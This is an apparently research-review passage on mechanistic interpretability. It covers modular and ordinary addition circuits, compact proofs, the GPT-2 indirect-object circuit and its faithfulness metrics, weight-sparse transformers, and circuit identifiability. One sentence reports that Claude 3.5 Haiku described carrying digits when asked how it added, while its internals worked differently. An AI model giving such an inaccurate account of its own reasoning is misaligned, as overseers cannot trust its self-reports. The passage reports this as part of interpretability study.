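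Wu and colleagues argued that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation permute a small set of vectors. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set, and the network needs a neuron for every pair. This explains why each neuron involves a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and why its inputs are constant on cosets.

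It also explained why networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same dimension. On the matrix account, the two should be equally easy to learn. The one learned more often has a smallest set of 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other has a smallest set of 10 and needs 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest sets, from smallest to largest, also ranked them from most to least often learned.

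### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

To compare their explanation with the coset account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). That paper developed the method on another toy task, which was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

Running such a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves how accurate it is. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. Researchers who understand the network can prove a minimum accuracy with fewer checks. Gross and colleagues knew that their network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They used part of the network's structure to show that checking sequences with at most three different numbers was enough to cover the rest. The resulting proof took about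 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9 per cent. A shorter proof, which took about 2²¹ operations, relied on more of the explanation and guaranteed at least 70 per cent.

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must hold in the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. An ablation might replace an unexplained part with its average, but the proof must allow that part to take whatever value weakens the guarantee most. Compact proofs therefore test both whether an explanation is accurate and whether it simplifies the model, which researchers usually judge separately. A false explanation gives a poor guarantee, and one that only restates the weights saves no work.

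For all 100 networks trained to combine shuffles, the coset explanation gave a lower bound of zero on accuracy. Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half the networks, its bound was also zero. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many differed from the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The researchers could therefore use the method to identify which networks they did not understand, even though all 100 had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported.

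Wu and colleagues point out that a bound of zero is not strong evidence that an explanation is false, since the proof may simply be loose. Yip and colleagues' proof for modular addition gave a loose bound. The error in their integral was 3 to 5 per cent, but without checking every input they could only prove that it was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, because they couldn't show why the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

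Gross and colleagues think this will be a serious obstacle in larger networks, where many small, patternless errors pass from one layer to the next. In practice the errors may cancel, but a proof has to allow for them adding up. So compact proofs are currently most useful for testing whether we understand toy networks. By this standard, Nanda and colleagues' account explained the frequencies well but barely explained the MLP.

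### Circles in language models

Ordinary addition is not modular, so a language model that adds 36 and 59 can't rely on the toy network's method alone. But the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, and a circle could supply it. If the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is 36 degrees. The 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. The model would still have to compute the rest of the answer to get 95 rather than 85 or 105.

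Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. In activation patching, inserting only the fitted helix for a number had most of the effect of inserting the full activation, so the models do use this representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models then add with a version of the clock algorithm. They showed that certain MLPs receive the helices of a and b and produce the helix of a + b, but they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, the same gap that researchers had faced in the toy network.

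Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion, partly from the same models. They identified a small number of MLP neurons that mattered for arithmetic and found that most followed a simple rule, such as firing when the result is between 150 and 180, or when an operand leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule more likely, and the right answer gets the most support. When they ablated the neurons for one kind of rule, the model did worse mainly on problems where that rule applied. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and argued that the models have no general algorithm for arithmetic.

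Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that adds a constant to a wave with period 10 and cuts off the negative part will fire only for numbers with certain last digits, so it looks like a rule about remainders. Many such neurons with different phases could together carry out the sum on a circle, as they do in Yip and colleagues' integral. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives evidence for this connection in Llama, where few neurons were involved in addition and they fell into groups by period. But calling the method a "clock" suggests that it works equally well for every pair of numbers, which neither study showed. The heuristics explain more naturally why a model might fail on problems for which it has too few neurons.

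An intervention could distinguish between the two views better than another measurement of fit. If a model adds by rotation, rotating the period-10 part of one input by 36 degrees should change the last digit of the answer by one for every pair of numbers. If it relies on narrower rules, the same rotation should fail for some pairs, and which pairs fail should depend on which rules are missing.

In a related experiment, *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained probes to find the circles during ordinary addition, then used them to alter Llama's activations on questions about cyclic concepts. Setting the circles to the values for a different number steered the answer towards that number. The intervention supplied the new number directly, so the result shows that later layers use the circles, but not how the model would have calculated the number. The circles had periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all the tasks.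 Llama was adding in base 10 even on questions where the toy network's method of using a circle that matches the length of the cycle would seem the obvious choice.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found a similar division of the work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, to follow the sum 36 + 59. One path estimated the answer at around 92. A parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, only 95 is close to the estimate. When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

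Lindsey and colleagues also tested parts of their account by changing features inside the model, and the results are evidence that these features contribute to the answer. They described the last-digit step as looking up an entry in a table, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a rotation. Both methods give the same last digit for all 100 pairs of digits, and a feature that responds to "6 plus 9" could be the output of either. So the findings don't conflict about what the two paths produce, and none of them establishes how a model obtains the last digit.

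### What decides whether circles form

The toy network suggests that circles appear when a network has to solve a modular problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on addition and varying how the tokenizer split the numbers. When an answer took several three-digit tokens, the model had to compute every token modulo 1,000, and circles formed. When the whole answer was one token, the model could succeed in several ways, and whether it formed circles depended on the optimizer. This result supports the toy explanation better than finding circles in another language model would, because it identifies something in the training that an engineer could change to get a different mechanism.

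*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a trained model can depend on a few waves. It studied models trained on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. Keeping the average MLP activation and five selected waves preserved the models' performance, and those waves were also necessary for it. The task was still modular, so this extends the toy result to a richer setting but doesn't show that ordinary language models add this way.

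*Convergent Evolution* also warns against inferring an algorithm from circles alone, because models can arrive at similar representations of numbers and use them in fundamentally different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a more demanding comparison. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variants of one network resemble the other network as closely as they resemble their own original. They tested the method on transformers they had programmed to solve a simple task in six different ways, and it told the six solutions apart. If it proves reliable for arithmetic, researchers could use it to test whether a small network and a language model add in the same way before working out how either does it.

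## Circuits for single tasks in GPT-2 and in sparse transformers

Researchers can try to explain all of a network that only adds numbers, but a language model does many things, so they usually choose one behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

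GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences of this kind. The average logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### What the 26 heads do

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding the repeated one, and giving the other. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does much the same with three main groups of heads.

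Three duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", read this position, and use it to change the queries of three name mover heads, also at "to", so that they attend less to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

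The other 16 heads belong to four smaller or less important groups. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Here the induction heads' output points to the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. Two negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. Eight backup name movers do little in the intact model, but take over if researchers disable the main name movers.

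### Working backwards with path patching

Wang and colleagues found these groups by starting from the output and looking for the heads that affect it directly. They used path patching, which blocks a head's indirect effects through later heads that read from it. Ordinary activation patching includes those indirect effects, so it can't isolate the direct one.

The method compares the original sentence with one with the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats. The experimenter stores the activations from both, then runs the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. The change can reach a chosen receiver, such as the final output or another head's query, only directly or through MLPs. In a last run, the experimenter gives the receiver this altered input and measures how much the logit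 difference falls.

When the final output was the receiver, the three name movers produced the largest falls. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of those heads as the receiver revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads.

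The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in activations from sentences that reversed or scrambled one signal at a time. The results roughly fit

logit difference = 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. If the position is reversed but the name is correct, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should now prefer "John". The measured value was −0.99. They fitted the formula to these same measurements, but it does give a numerical answer to a "what if things had been different" question about a real language model.

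### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of its 26 heads at the word positions where they claimed each head matters. They replaced all other head outputs with averages over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so by their measure of faithfulness the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

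A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If F measures performance, M is the model and C the circuit, then knocking out any set K of the circuit's heads should affect both equally, so that

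|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

stays small. In the example, knocking out the one known circuit leaves C with nothing, while M still works.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model. But a search for the heads that would maximise the difference found one of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. For some interventions, then, the circuit predicts the model's behaviour very poorly. Backup heads provide such redundancy, so disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

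Minimality requires that every head in the circuit matter, at least when some other heads are removed. Every head met this requirement, but some contributed only about 1 per cent of the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the simpler circuit scores better on faithfulness even though it leaves out more of the mechanism. Knocking out random sets of heads and whole groups showed that it was less complete, but the deliberate search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

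### A score that changes with the method

The figure of 87 per cent also depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, using activations from single sentences instead of averages, and ablating every word position instead of only some. Depending on the combination, faithfulness could be below 0 per cent or above 100. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, and the test that best matches this description gave a median well over 100 per cent, which means that on this test the parts outside the circuit lowered the model's performance.

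The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging before dividing gives 89 per cent, while calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the other method. They also found that the percentage varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

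There often isn't one correct ablation method. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. As Miller and colleagues put it, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Researchers can deal with this by stating exactly what the circuit is meant to explain. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the ablation method used to measure it.

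### Sentences the algorithm should fail on

Wang and colleagues used their account to predict the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. This fell to 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John, the name that was already repeated.

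The prediction was right, but the three-step algorithm should fail every time both names are repeated, not just occasionally, because it would discard both and have no answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that on such sentences the model still favoured the right name by a logit difference of 2.12, and the circuit alone favoured it by 2.72. When "Mary" appeared three times, the model's logit difference fell to 1.23, while the circuit's was 3.17, or 259 per cent of the model's.

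The circuit succeeded because the test's ablation inadvertently gave it the answer, in effect. The ablation cuts every path into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", so these heads can only signal that John is repeated. In the full model, they also receive information about the repeated "Mary", and one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two names.

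Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when she appears three times. These circuits recovered 77 and 78 per cent of the model's performance. The researchers considered this surprisingly good generalization. That is true of the list of heads, but the simple algorithm did not generalize, because it gives no rule for choosing between two repeated names. They did find one clue to such a rule, a previous-token head that attends more to whichever name came first.

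Newer studies mostly find circuits automatically, and IOI is still their usual test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses GPT-2 small's known heads to check six circuit-finding algorithms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a circuit found on two-person sentences and limited to 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections. Its faithfulness, for which 1 is a perfect match, was −0.62 on three-person sentences but also only 0.07 on two-person sentences, so the change of prompt explains only part of the failure.

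The size of a circuit depends on the faithfulness score researchers require. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version trained to resist misleading inputs. At 85 per cent faithfulness on IOI, the two models' circuits were the same size. Above about 90 per cent, the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit. Whether one model appears to have a simpler mechanism than the other therefore depends on the threshold.

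### How the "full" description simplifies

Wang and colleagues' circuit is about as close as researchers have come to a full circuit description in an ordinary language model, but it still simplifies a great deal. It covers one task, in 15 similarly structured sentence templates, and one baseline, the three-name sentences. It also leaves the MLPs almost entirely unexplained. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work.

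Leaving out how the MLPs work is an abstraction, but holding the other heads at their average outputs is closer to an idealization, since in the real model those heads respond to each sentence. On Strevens's account, this is legitimate only if those responses make no difference to the result. The scores above 100 per cent and the sentences with two repeated names show that the responses do make a difference.

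Relaxing these simplifications quickly makes a description harder to use. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the same three criteria to learning from examples in a prompt, in a model more than twice as deep as GPT-2 small. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so again it did not match the model, and few people could reason about that many heads at once.

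### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

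Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream. This discourages the network from spreading one feature over many channels or using more neurons than it needs. Ordinary ("dense") networks do both, which is a large part of why they are hard to understand.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a set of on/off switches, one for every neuron, attention channel, and place where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel. The training rewarded low loss on the task and few parts switched on. Any part switched off was fixed at its average value over the whole training text. This is a stricter baseline than the one Wang and colleagues used, which averaged over sentences with the same grammar. The target loss was usually 0.15, equivalent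 to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

At any target loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit from the network severely damaged performance on the task.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model chooses the matching mark with a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections.

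Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The key lets the last position in the text find the opening mark, and the head then copies a positive number there for a double mark or a negative number for a single one. The sign of that number determines the output. The head's query is nearly constant, and replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training text raised the loss only slightly.

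Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. A later head uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, the same as one in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with all its other parts switched on. The researchers also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

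These predictions are better evidence than a faithfulness score on the original task because they concerned the intact network on new inputs. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. They also had to manually remove or rescale some redundant parts of the bracket circuit.

Most of a sparse network remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when single weights matter. They tested each description by disabling the weight first wherever the description didn't apply, then wherever it did. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a description that held up on new text, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models.

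### Circuits that pruning creates

Switching off most of a network can produce a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned them for a nonsense task, in which the model had to end a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of only about 30 parts was enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

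Some components also played a different role after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a component tracked whether the first name was male or female, but in the intact model its final activation didn't depend on that name.

In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used this second rule. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, although the intact model got 81 per cent of such sentences right.

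Gao and colleagues replaced the deleted parts with averages. Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing circuits by size and loss alone than against the circuits in the OpenAI study, whose predictions held in the intact model. A commenter suggested a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which unwanted parts to disable to do the most damage. A circuit that works only when exactly the right parts are disabled would fail this test.

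Redundancy, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, also remains a problem in sparse transformers. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability that the model gave to its predicted word. But deleting the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases, so other pathways supported some of the models' predictions.

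### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero also makes predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could make models more capable and their circuits smaller by enlarging the whole network, but they had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

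Leo Gao, the study's first author, considers the need to train new models a downside, but says in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

Gao's larger aim is to understand neural networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends this aim against researchers who have turned to more limited methods with quicker benefits. Gao compares those methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and sometimes misleading clues. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so knowing why a safety method works would give researchers a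 better chance of telling when it will stop working.

He thinks the field can measure its progress because every explanation currently scores zero on its strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. As evidence of progress, he points to sparse circuits that explain behaviours using about six channels and neurons. The IOI circuit, which explains a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each and doesn't account for the MLPs. His next goal is an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from which researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

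One commenter replied, much as Lillicrap and Kording had argued, that AI systems absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to understand them fully. The commenter added that answering one question at a time wouldn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network could overturn it. The backup and negative name movers are examples of such structure. The commenter also doubted that ambitious research would still differ from pragmatic research if ambitious researchers settled for answers that are only more robust than before.

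The objection is convincing against complete understanding of a large model, but Gao's debugging argument requires only partial understanding. An engineer who knew that a model counts brackets by averaging could predict and correct its errors on long lists without understanding how it writes comments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and their 20 tasks are too easy to test this.

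### Is a sparse network a toy model?

Gao concedes that his team's circuits are harder to compare with the IOI circuit because the team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. By Liu's definition, these are toy models in two respects, because both the network and the data are simplified. Larger language models wrote the Python code in the data and made part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. A sparse circuit can therefore be a how-actually explanation of the sparse network but only a how-possibly explanation of a dense one.

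There is some evidence that findings from sparse models transfer to dense ones. The tokens that are hard to predict are about as similar between sparse and dense models as between two dense models with different random starts. This is weak evidence, because different mechanisms can fail on the same text. The bracket circuit provides better evidence, since dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may average brackets too, although other ways of counting could also fail as lists get longer.

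Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges between the two at every layer, so that a calculation could start in one model and finish in the other. Then they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. Given a double-quoted string, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

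These interventions show that the dense model has a usable representation of the opening mark, but not that it finds and copies the mark with the same few parts as the sparse circuit. To test that, researchers would have to use the sparse circuit to predict which ablations in the dense model destroy the behaviour.

The circuits in a sparse model may well differ from those in the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, and the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only 40 to 50 per cent. The paper treats this as expected because the aim was to reorganize the computation into a simpler form. This explanation is reasonable for someone who plans to use the sparse model, but not for someone who wants to know how the original worked.

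The overlap is also hard to measure. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple proofs. The two kinds shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They appeared to share many of their most important attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random.

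Other researchers are trying to find small circuits without changing the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread hope to identify the connections in a dense model that are only side effects of superposition. Removing those connections would leave a sparse model made from the original weights, which would avoid much of the problem of transfer.

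## Small networks used to test circuit-finding methods

A circuit found in GPT-2 or a sparse transformer is only as trustworthy as the method that found it. Nobody knows the correct circuits in GPT-2, so it is hard to tell a sound method from one that produces convincing mistakes. Researchers can instead test methods on tiny networks, which they either build to a known design or make so small that a computer can check every possible circuit. Such a test is useful even if the network doesn't closely resemble a language model, as long as a sound method ought to get it right.

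### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the field's usual tests. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions of a model allow only one value for it. They trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They then tried two strategies that together cover most research on circuits.

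In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit, then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues applied this by running every possible circuit as a stand-alone network and keeping those that made no mistakes. They then listed every way to label each remaining circuit's neurons with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. In the "what-then-where" strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for groups of neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would.

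In one network, the first strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The second strategy tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Two teams had already given different accounts of the same shuffle-combining networks, but here a computer generated thousands of competing accounts of a single network, and all of them passed.

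Some of these competing interpretations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues describe one XOR network with several hidden neurons. Call two neurons in its second hidden layer P and Q. When the inputs differ, P is off and Q is on. When both inputs are 0, P and Q are both on, and when both inputs are 1, only P is on. One interpretation is that the output is 1 whenever P is off, and another is that Q must also be on. No input turns both neurons off, so both interpretations fit every ordinary run.

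A researcher could distinguish the two interpretations with a single patch, by running the network on inputs that differ, so that P is off, and replacing Q's activation with its value from a run where both inputs are 1. Under the first interpretation, the output would stay at 1, and under the second it would change to 0. So there are 45,543 interpretations partly because the test was weak and checked labels only against ordinary runs. But the 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions.

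The count also grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation. The true number of interpretations is higher, because in these experiments Méloux and colleagues searched only for circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network.

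### Which experiments narrow the list

In 2026, a series of experiments called *Which Circuit is it?* looked for tests that would narrow down the candidate circuits in a similar XOR network. Several circuits computed XOR perfectly. Two leading candidates also matched the full network's outputs about equally well when the researchers added noise to the inputs or made them much larger than any in training, so comparing outputs wasn't enough to choose between them.

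Setting neurons inside the circuit to values from their normal range slightly favoured one candidate. Extreme values for these neurons were uninformative, because the neurons' responses level off and most candidates passed. Extreme values for neurons outside the circuit were also uninformative, because every candidate failed.

The clearest result came from treating the whole circuit as one component and swapping it between two runs. The researchers first tested whether the circuit could carry the right answer into another run and whether replacing it destroyed the answer, and many candidates passed. They then swapped everything outside the circuit. If a circuit is complete, the rest of the network should neither carry the answer nor be needed for it, and one candidate scored highest on both tests. Several ways of wiring that candidate's neurons scored the same, so the tests had identified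 the neurons but not the connections between them.

The direction of a patch also affects which components it finds. Suppose an output is on only if A and B are both on. Patching either one from a failed run into a working run switches the output off, so this direction finds both. Patching just one from a working run into a failed run has no effect, so that direction finds neither. If A or B alone is enough, the pattern reverses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this as one of several reasons to doubt that a recovered circuit uniquely identifies the mechanism.

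### Matching an algorithm to a network

The what-then-where strategy relies on a theory called causal abstraction. According to this theory, an algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching results. In symbols,

τ(N_i) = A_ω(i)

where N_i is the state of the network after an intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables.

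Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a small network, which a slightly simplified version makes easy to follow. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether the first pair and the second pair are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The answer for 1, 1, 0, 0 is yes, because both pairs match. For 1, 0, 0, 0 it is no. The obvious algorithm checks whether x₁ = x₂, checks whether x₃ = x₄, and compares the two results. The network's first hidden layer computes

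h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

and its later layers compare h₁ + h₂ with h₃ + h₄. The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they can stand for the algorithm's first step.

One can test this by running the network on 1, 1, 0, 0 and patching in h₁ and h₂ from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets the first check to "different", which changes the answer from yes to no. In the network, h₁ rises from 0 to 1, the two sums are no longer equal, and the answer also becomes no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such patches for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

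The test can rule out an algorithm that gives the right answers but isn't the one the network uses. For example, an algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ is correct on all 16 possible inputs. But the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave all four hidden neurons at zero, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. The layer has lost information this algorithm needs, so no group of its neurons can represent the algorithm's steps.

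Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a similar task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's steps, but did find a match after rotating the activation space. A function that re-describes the activations in this way is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible so that an experimenter can change one of the new variables and convert the result back into activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. The variables' locations and the value of the whole test both depend on the map.

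### Alignment without learning

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under causal abstraction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if there are no limits on the alignment map and four other conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must be able to lead to every output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

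The theorem doesn't apply to the small network above because its first layer gives different inputs the same activations. A language model is far larger, and Sutter and colleagues argue that its layers lose almost nothing about the input. The proof then works roughly like a lookup table. Because each activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can assign it whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. The map can also match each combination of values that an intervention could produce to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

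Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as alignment maps. One algorithm was for indirect object identification, the name-completion task that the GPT-2 circuit performs. Its one intermediate step checks whether the two names come in the same order the second time. The language models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million weights.

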